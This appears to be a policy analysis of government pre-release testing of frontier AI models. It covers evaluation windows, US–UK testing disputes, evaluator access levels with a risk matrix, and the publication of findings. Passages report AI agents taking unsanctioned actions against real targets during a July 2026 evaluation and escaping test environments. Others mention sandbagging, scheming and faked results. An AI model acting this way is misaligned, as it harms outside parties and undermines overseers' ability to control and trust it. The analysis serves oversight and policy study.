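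The case for 30 days is that it is close to what specialists recommend. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days (four weeks) is appropriate for most severe risks and test methods, according to miclchen, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, contains a similar figure for substantially new systems. However, the European figure is a minimum and the American one a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model on a Monday and releases it to partners that Wednesday stays within the wording of the order.

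With 90 days, evaluators could run larger studies with people, and officials could fix many of the weaknesses that a model found in government systems. But developers now replace their models faster than that. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only 73 days apart. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the date of Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Mythos 5 followed 63 days later, on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026), and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after that. If Anthropic had waited 90 days each time, its next model might have been ready before it could release the previous one.

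Thirty days looks like a reasonable compromise if evaluators get close to that in practice. Extending access from three working days to twenty would improve testing far more than extending it from 30 calendar days to 90.

### Which event starts the clock

The order's 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners. Engadget described them as running up to public release, and the two dates are easy to confuse because they are often close. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic released one new model in two forms on the same day. Fable 5, with extra safeguards, went to everyone, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small number of partners.

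Because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April and held it back from general release. Two months later the public got Fable 5, a newer model. A deadline tied to public release would therefore have set no date for testing Mythos Preview, although outside organisations were already using it. Partners also tend to get looser safeguards than the public, so a careless or dishonest partner could do harm from the first day. Public release is a better time to check safeguards, because by then the developer has usually settled which filters customers will face.

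Some risks arise before any outsider has the model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored use inside the company. Long tasks with network access were hard to test in so short a time. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but wants control to depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

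OpenAI has also moved its own checks earlier. OpenAI says Astra had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff could use it internally, and that the company restricted its use for an initial period. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, warned that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". The models that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments that summer did so during testing, so a government test just before release would have come too late to prevent those escapes.

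Starting the evaluation period at internal use would also cause problems. Training produces many checkpoints, and a company may use several of them without selling any. Small government institutes could spend much of their time on versions that are never released, and developers would have to reveal more about unfinished work. A workable rule might require tests for misuse before the first outside organisation gets the model, and tests for loss of control before the company lets the model act with tools on its internal network. The order's window provides only for the first set of tests, and only for models with advanced cyber abilities.

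Evaluators can also test safeguards on an ongoing basis. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI described the work as continuing and not tied to any one launch. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its jailbreak-detection filters, and testers found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Ongoing testing works well for filters because a developer can carry them over from one model to the next. It helps less with a new model's abilities, which testers cannot measure until they have the model.

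### Who tests first

In 2024 the British and American institutes tested the same models at the same time, but in September 2026 the White House wanted the British to wait until the Americans had finished testing.

The dispute began with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. American testing organisations got access, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Kelly. Stan reported that Anthropic described the model in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the decision caused concern among British officials and inside AISI.

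Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made available for general use with stricter safeguards, so testers at Britain's AISI could presumably still study Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers. But the stricter safeguards block some tasks in biology and cyber security, and testers would use those tasks to measure the model's most dangerous abilities.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the US came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy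 for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and the US has many systems to repair. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and wants the model for testing, so letting it test at the same time would add little risk, especially once private partners have the model too. The claim that the policy is consistent is also hard to reconcile with AISI having tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. Perhaps US agencies had already finished with Astra by then, but if not, officials had not applied the policy to every model.

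Testing in sequence disadvantages whoever goes second. If US agencies used their full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, AISI would get no time before release. Waiting for AISI would delay the launch further. In the two cases with known dates, AISI started work 7 and 11 days before launch, so even a short US overrun could use up all its time.

It is unclear whether the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher wrote that it did, while Stan reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. The model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and officials may have made the request privately before then. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

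The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher added that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

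*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), published in November, says access "was restored" after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. The October reports say companies were allowed to share models, but don't name any model that AISI then received. AISI may well have resumed its tests, though the public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Washington dropped its objection.

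Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British testing companies grow and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. This would make AISI more useful if access were interrupted again, but it would not get AISI an unreleased model that a developer wanted to withhold. They note that Parliament would have to change the law for AISI to get such a model.

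## What evaluators are allowed to see and do

A developer that shares a model before release decides how much access to give evaluators. It may offer little more than ordinary customer access, or it may turn off the filters, share internal documents and let evaluators alter the model. The British and American institutes have mostly worked between these extremes. They have received versions without safeguards and considerable inside information about filters. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts don't mention access to weights or fine-tuning (training a model further on examples the tester chooses).

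### From a customer's login to the weights

An evaluator who uses the public interface sees what any customer sees. They can test whether the finished product's filters stop an ordinary user, but not what the model could do without those filters, and they can test only after release. This access adds little to the risks the developer already takes with its customers.

Early access through an API lets testers connect their own software to an unreleased model and send it thousands of automated requests. They can then measure the model's abilities while the developer still has time to change its plans. However, the model's refusals can hide its real ability, and the developer risks leaks and the theft of a tester's login.

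Reduced-safeguard versions avoid the refusals, so testers learn how much help the model could give to someone who had already beaten its protections, but not how hard those protections are to beat. Anthropic gave versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected to government testers, who developed attacks on the less protected versions before trying them on the more protected ones. Giving access to reduced-safeguard versions is much riskier for the developer, because anyone who gets hold of the test account has a model that refuses very little.

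A model's written reasoning helps testers work out why it did something. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, and the final answer can look the same in both cases. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to the reasoning so that they could catch sandbagging and scheming (when a model covertly pursues its own aims) that might not show up anywhere else. Testers still can't be sure that the reasoning accurately reflects why the model acted as it did, especially with a model like Astra, which can largely follow restrictions on how it words its reasoning. By sharing the reasoning, the developer also risks giving a competitor good material for training an imitation.

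Evaluators can use documents on a model's safeguards, such as how a filter works, to target likely weak points. They can use documents on its training to check whether the training data included the test questions. They still have to test whether the safeguards work as described. A leaked list of known weaknesses would help attackers, and leaked training methods would help competitors.

Fine-tuning a model lets evaluators find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to show it, which ordinary testing can't determine. If a little extra training brings the ability out, the model already had it. But the altered model is no longer the one customers will use, and the developer has let an outsider make a version with its protections trained away.

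Evaluators who hold the weights can study the model's internal activity, compare it with what the model writes, and run tests the developer can't watch. They may not understand what they find, since researchers can still explain only part of what goes on inside a large model. This level of access is the most dangerous for the developer, because a stolen copy of the weights can't be recovered. Developers don't always grant the levels in this order, and one may share documents about its filters while withholding the model's reasoning.

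### The access and risk matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines which kinds of access create which security risks. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, divides access into three broad levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and see its answers. With grey-box access, they also get some access to its inner workings, such as seeing its raw reasoning or fine-tuning it. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

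The matrix then rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one, and "manipulation" means altering the model itself, for example by planting a back door. "Lingering access" is access that still works after the evaluation has ended. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
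|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | — | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | — | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | — |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | — | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | — | — | Low | Medium | — | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | — | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | — |
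| Evaluation data and results | — | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | — |
| Tools and outside connections | — | — | — | Medium | — | — | — | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means that this kind of access is a main route to the harm and that an attack would be much harder without it, not that an attack is likely. Plain questions and answers rate high for safety bypass because most jailbreaks need nothing more. Overall, the three authors consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, and question-and-answer access and access to evaluation results the least dangerous.

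The ratings came mainly from three online workshops held between October and December 2025 with engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from the developers. Including individual consultations, 39 experts contributed. They commented on drafts of the matrix between sessions, and participants and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. The authors also drew on published research and reported incidents, though many of those incidents didn't involve evaluators. The matrix is therefore a record of informed opinion, and the authors call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project. A developer has an interest in making access look dangerous, but the paper argues for making deeper access workable, so any bias isn't obvious.

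In one of the report's examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The report suggests controls that would make a repeat less likely. Evaluators could work with weights in an environment that prevents copying them out, with logged sessions and logins that expire automatically.

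The matrix fits government testing imperfectly. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A state institute may have better security than a small nonprofit, but foreign spies also have more reason to attack it. The matrix also has no separate row for a model version that the developer supplies with reduced safeguards, the kind of deeper access governments use most. It deals with people who misuse access or make mistakes. The paper mentions the risk of models misbehaving on their own but mostly sets it aside, and two months later evaluators were unprepared for that risk.

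### What governments have had since 2024

The joint British and American tests of autumn 2024 needed little more than early access to the models through a programming interface. The institutes' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in a closed environment, and the cycle repeated. The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. They left out safeguards for o1 because the early version they had lacked some of the protections planned for release, and they would have learned little about the public product from testing them.

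US AISI and UK AISI put a disclaimer near the front of both reports saying that nobody should take the results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered only a few fields, the methods were still changing, and the size of a risk depends on many things the institutes didn't measure. They also warned against using the scores to rank models. Besides being legally cautious, the disclaimer helps prevent companies from presenting a government test as government approval.

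On the American side, specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak.

Around the same time, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Because they had the model's open weights, they could have run almost any test, but according to NIST they ran three standard benchmarks, including one that covers fourteen languages. They did this to practise testing together, and the members acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

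Access to closed models had become much deeper by 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for its work on biological misuse, AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" models, OpenAI's internal policy on such misuse, and the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations. On request, OpenAI also switched off individual protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. It built special configurations in response to AISI's results. The two teams met about once a week.

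Anthropic gave both institutes similar information: details of how its safeguards fit together, lists of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests its filters were supposed to block. Testers could also see the scores the filters gave each attempt. An attacker normally learns only that a message failed, but a tester who sees the scores can tell when one failed narrowly and try a small variation.

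CAISI's access to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's assistant that can operate a computer, was more limited before release. According to OpenAI, early access helped the team understand how the system worked, and the team attacked it after the launch.

CAISI also often gets versions of models with reduced safeguards, though NIST gave no figure and named no developer. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, but officials can't type secret knowledge about weapons into a system if the company running it keeps a copy. One solution is for the developer to store nothing, and OpenAI has offered some outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". Another is to run the model on government machines, which would require the developer to hand over the weights or a sealed copy of them. NIST did not say which method CAISI uses when it announced the agreements in May 2026.

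Officials can also use their knowledge to help build a product's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects nuclear misuse, and then ran the filter on real conversations with Claude.

AISI says its safeguard work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. An unprotected model is most useful for the first purpose, while the second depends more on prototypes and documents. In their accounts, the developers focus on filters, where a company gains most from outside help. They say less about training data or a model's internals, which evaluators would need to check a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

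The European Union's code of practice could expand evaluators' access. Its signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including unprotected versions and internal parts of the model where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that "sufficient" has no agreed interpretation.

### Why a weak test understates ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Access to tools can change the result. US AISI and UK AISI reported that in the 2024 test of Sonnet, the model without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every area of practical biology tested except reading tables, but with tools it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

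The number of attempts also affects the results. In CAISI's hacking test, o1 solved 35% of the 40 tasks in an average attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts, a gain of about four tasks. The ten-attempt figure matters more for an attacker who can check whether an attack worked. If every attempt had the same independent 35% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved almost all of them. The much smaller gain shows that o1 could do some tasks fairly reliably and others not at all, and that extra attempts helped only with the few in between.

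These scores are also less precise than they look. o1 solved 45% of the tasks in ten tries, and the best older model solved 35%. With only 40 tasks, the method US AISI and UK AISI used gives a standard error of about eight points for each model. That figure accounts for the choice of tasks but not for the quality of the software around the model, which could change the scores more. In AISI's own set of challenges, o1 solved 79% of the tasks at the level of a technical non-expert, compared with 90% for the best older model. o1 may have been worse at these tasks, or its trouble with tools and formatting may have held it back.

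Evaluators are also limited by money. In both 2024 tests, the institutes spent far less on running the models than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks. A determined attacker or a state could afford many more attempts.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of underestimating a model's abilities in several ways. The institutes practised on a small set of tasks first and gave the models tools for programming and editing files, along with a reverse-engineering program for the cyber tests. They also added simple mechanisms to help o1 recover from its formatting mistakes. In the Sonnet test, they tuned their software to suit Sonnet. This was unfair to the other models, but it made sense because the main question was whether the new model might be more dangerous than those already on sale. Access to the model's reasoning and to versions with reduced safeguards also helps.

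Deep access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. AISI tested with account bans switched off and could see the monitors' reasoning, so OpenAI thinks malicious users would have had much more trouble finding the failures AISI found. Late in the testing, developing an attack that beat the whole system set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. Testers therefore have to measure both the worst a model can do and how likely an outsider is to get that far, which requires different configurations.

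### AISI's incident of July 2026

Evaluators with this kind of access also have to keep a model without safeguards under control. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that it had failed to do so. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine evaluation that compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do.

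AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Selected customers had been using both models since June, so this was not a pre-release test, but AISI uses the same kind of configuration in those tests.

Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and went out of bounds in nine of them. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent, and the runs affected one another. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

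AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, by stopping the runs and isolating the machines, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, counted five possible contributing factors in AISI's longer technical report. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed. OpenAI (2026) adds, however,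 that the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and conceded that it should have reconsidered sooner.

AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default, and staff must now justify it for each evaluation. It is building finer controls into its cyber ranges and introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, along with extra checks that a task has a legitimate solution. Evaluators should also assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions. AISI began to audit past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR.

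Private evaluators had similar trouble that month. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that models in a supposedly offline test had reached the internet because of a configuration error, and that one of them had broken into a real website. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported three incidents at an outside evaluator the next day, also after a configuration error. So a rule against internet access would not have been enough without a check that the connection was off.

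The developers responded by tightening the terms of access. Reuters reported that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic says evaluators must now meet security requirements before they can run those models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and of what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

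### What the incident means for deep access

One could argue that governments should not have unprotected models at all. A public body exposed the people the agents targeted to an experiment they had not agreed to take part in. Every additional evaluator with such a model is another place where a configuration error can cause harm, and at least two evaluators made serious mistakes within a few weeks.

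But the same access let AISI find the behaviour. It had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. With the filters on, testers might have seen a series of blocked requests and learned much less about what the models would try. A developer that plans to use a model internally without filters needs to know what it would try, as do partners who get versions with looser safeguards.

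The danger came from giving a model without filters an open internet connection. Evaluators can usually avoid combining the two, as AISI did when it later tested Astra in simulations. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong, though the company cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. The weakness of simulations is that a model may act differently if it suspects that nothing is real, and even in July AISI couldn't establish how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

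The incident is a poor argument against sharing reasoning, documents or training information. Nobody stole a model, and investigators need more of this material to explain what the agents did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has argued that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data. METR had by then documented 44 cases of agents defying users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results.

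Security failures give developers a legitimate reason to refuse access. Weeks after the incident, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 when that model was also limited to selected American organisations. Ticong found no stated reason for the difference. The White House's request explains the refusal at least as well as the incident does, and OpenAI still shared Astra with AISI. An independent security standard for evaluators would make such refusals easier to judge, because developers currently both set the requirements and decide whether evaluators have met them.

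## Who learns what the evaluators found

Government evaluators usually share their findings about an unreleased model with the developer first, then with other officials, and last, if at all, with the public. Most of these steps follow habit and agreements whose full terms are private, so outsiders can often see who withheld a finding without knowing which rule allowed it.

### The developer and other officials

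Developers learn of findings early because only they can fix the model. In their joint tests in 2024, the British and American institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. In 2025, AISI met with OpenAI's safeguards team about once a week.

Under Executive Order 14409, developers of models with advanced cyber abilities are less certain to learn what evaluators found. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in a letter about the order that the director of the National Security Agency decides when sharing is appropriate. A developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which results put it over the secret threshold. This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but withholding results can also keep the developer from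 fixing weaknesses that evaluators found.

Several offices may see the results. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the American framework who say that officials from various parts of the administration will share the review. Models would stay in high-security environments, with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Axios reported no similar limit on who may read the findings. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may also face more probing questions about their training data, model designs and internal attack tests. If so, the government will also hold some of the developers' own findings.

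Britain's AISI is part of a government department, so it can brief ministers directly. Its agreements with developers may limit what it passes on, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

### Allies and lawmakers

The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share information and were still working together after Trump signed the order. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model did. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but they pooled those models' results and didn't name them.

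It is unclear what allies will learn about unreleased American models under the new framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, it limited the institute's findings as well as its access, because without testing a model AISI has to rely on its ally's account of what the model can do.

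Members of Congress have learned about much of this from the press. After reading that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, Budd wrote on 26 June to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

On 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why documents about its testing agreements had disappeared. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, but his letter could not compel one. A committee can issue a subpoena, but its minority members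 generally can't do so alone.

British lawmakers have also depended on what companies chose to tell them, as in the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the public has seen since 2024

The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 remain among the fullest public accounts of government testing before a model's release. They named the model, explained which version the testers had, gave the number of tasks and attempts, estimated the margin of error and listed problems with the tests. A sceptical reader could use these details to argue that a particular score was too low.

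In 2025 the public learned more from the developers. System cards recorded that the institutes had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes on safeguards. The advantage of a passage in a system card is that it can appear on launch day, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. But the developer edits the card, and even when evaluators write their own contribution, the developer chooses what surrounds it.

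AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pooled results across many models, which let AISI report that it had broken the safeguards of every model it tested, without singling out one company. Pooling also meant that no company had to answer for the result, and that customers learned little to help them choose between products.

By the summer of 2026, AISI was again publishing reports about named models. Its report on GPT-6 Astra shows why readers need both an institute's account and a developer's.

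### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card, published on launch day, covered AISI's monitoring tests and noted what the institute had not finished. It left out the unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, which AISI reported 25 days later. Until then, readers had only OpenAI's more favourable result on whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope.

AISI's report also has gaps. It covers what Astra attempts without permission when the cyber filters are off, so it can't show how often the released product would do the same. It is also a poor guide to how much damage a determined attacker could do with the model. The system card has better evidence on that, including the browser attack and Irregular's tests. Neither account makes clear which days AISI had access.

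The delay may just be the time AISI needed to write its report. But OpenAI benefited from a government test on launch day, before the most awkward result was public. A developer can quote an evaluator accurately and still give readers the wrong impression if the rest of the findings are not yet public.

### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working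 with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

In November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several later items:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese open model |
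| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI | A Chinese model, shortly before its planned open release |
| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | A Chinese open model |
| Autumn or later | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing | Methods |
| Autumn or later | Draft guide to measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Methods |

The list has no report devoted to an American model since the halt, and apparently none between the joint tests of late 2024 and the halt. CAISI's published evaluations in that earlier period dealt with DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The June instruction therefore seems to have made an existing practice mandatory, but it also meant that CAISI could no longer choose to publish a worrying result about an American model.

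American models do appear in the newer reports for comparison. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can infer roughly where those two American models stand, but the models were six and four months old by then. The Kimi K3 report, published six days later, compared the Chinese model with newer American ones without naming them.

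The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate such models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI reported on censorship in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Khanna, citing press reports, complained that the latest evaluations had dropped the subject. CAISI's published key findings on GLM-5.2 cover abilities and safeguards but do not mention censorship.

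These reports are hard to reconcile with the fear that published findings help attackers. On 23 July the two institutes announced that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. If a general statement about weak safeguards were too dangerous to publish, publishing one just before that release would have been especially risky. Presumably the institutes judged that an attacker could learn as much by trying the model, while a company about to install it might not. The same reasoning would apply to an American model after its release, with the obvious difference that bad publicity for Kimi K3 harms no American company.

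### A seven-page framework that officials won't publish

The executive order classifies the process for benchmarking models and the threshold for a covered frontier model. It does not classify the voluntary framework for giving the government access, and policymakers had expected to see the details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration then decided to give them only to the companies taking part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the framework.

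Leaks have revealed a few details of the framework. Axios' sources said that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This makes the findings more relevant to the released product but leaves the developer less time to act on them.

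The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products. That claim overstates what a voluntary framework does on paper, though it fits the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed the framework only "very partly".

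The organisation then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government still had to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

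The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers about which trusted partners officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the written framework. The remaining record is a draft executive order on AI security, which the government cited as its record on the framework's legal authority.

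Officials withheld the messages partly as confidential business information, because the names came from customer lists that developers had submitted, which are plausibly trade secrets. For the framework, they cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Parts of the framework may be classified, or officials may have classified it after that remark. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

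Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concerns that companies without a briefing won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but smaller companies can't prepare for a review if they haven't seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the administration to publish the framework's text, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

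### The case for keeping findings private

Evaluators handle material that nobody should publish, such as developers' lists of known vulnerabilities. A working jailbreak is useful to anyone who can copy it. An enemy might also learn from classified test results which step in making a weapon American officials consider hardest.

Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. Testers learn more when a developer's engineers tell them where a filter is weak, and engineers may say less if they expect the weakness to be made public. In a voluntary system, a developer can also stop sharing altogether, so an evaluator that published everything might produce better reports but on fewer models.

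This argument depends on how developers react to publicity, and the evidence is mixed. After AISI named OpenAI and Anthropic models in its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI still shared Astra before release, while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, possibly for other reasons. In the US, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt, which does not suggest that it feared CAISI's reports.

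Published results can also mislead, but the disclaimers in the 2024 reports addressed that risk without keeping the scores secret.

### The case for publishing

People outside government can't judge the quality of a test if they never see its findings. The Associated Press story on ABC News compares AI with car safety, where American regulators crash-test cars and publish the data. It also reports that some critics fear findings could be altered or muted under a new arrangement in which CAISI reports informally to a White House office. Publishing the findings wouldn't prevent such changes, but it would make them easier to notice, particularly if evaluators published their methods in advance.

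Budd's letter argues instead that open findings help other researchers and the organisations that build tests, which in turn helps American developers. Evaluators can share some lessons without naming a model, as CAISI did in its guidance on handling incidents. But a research group trying to explain a result needs to know which model produced it and under what conditions.

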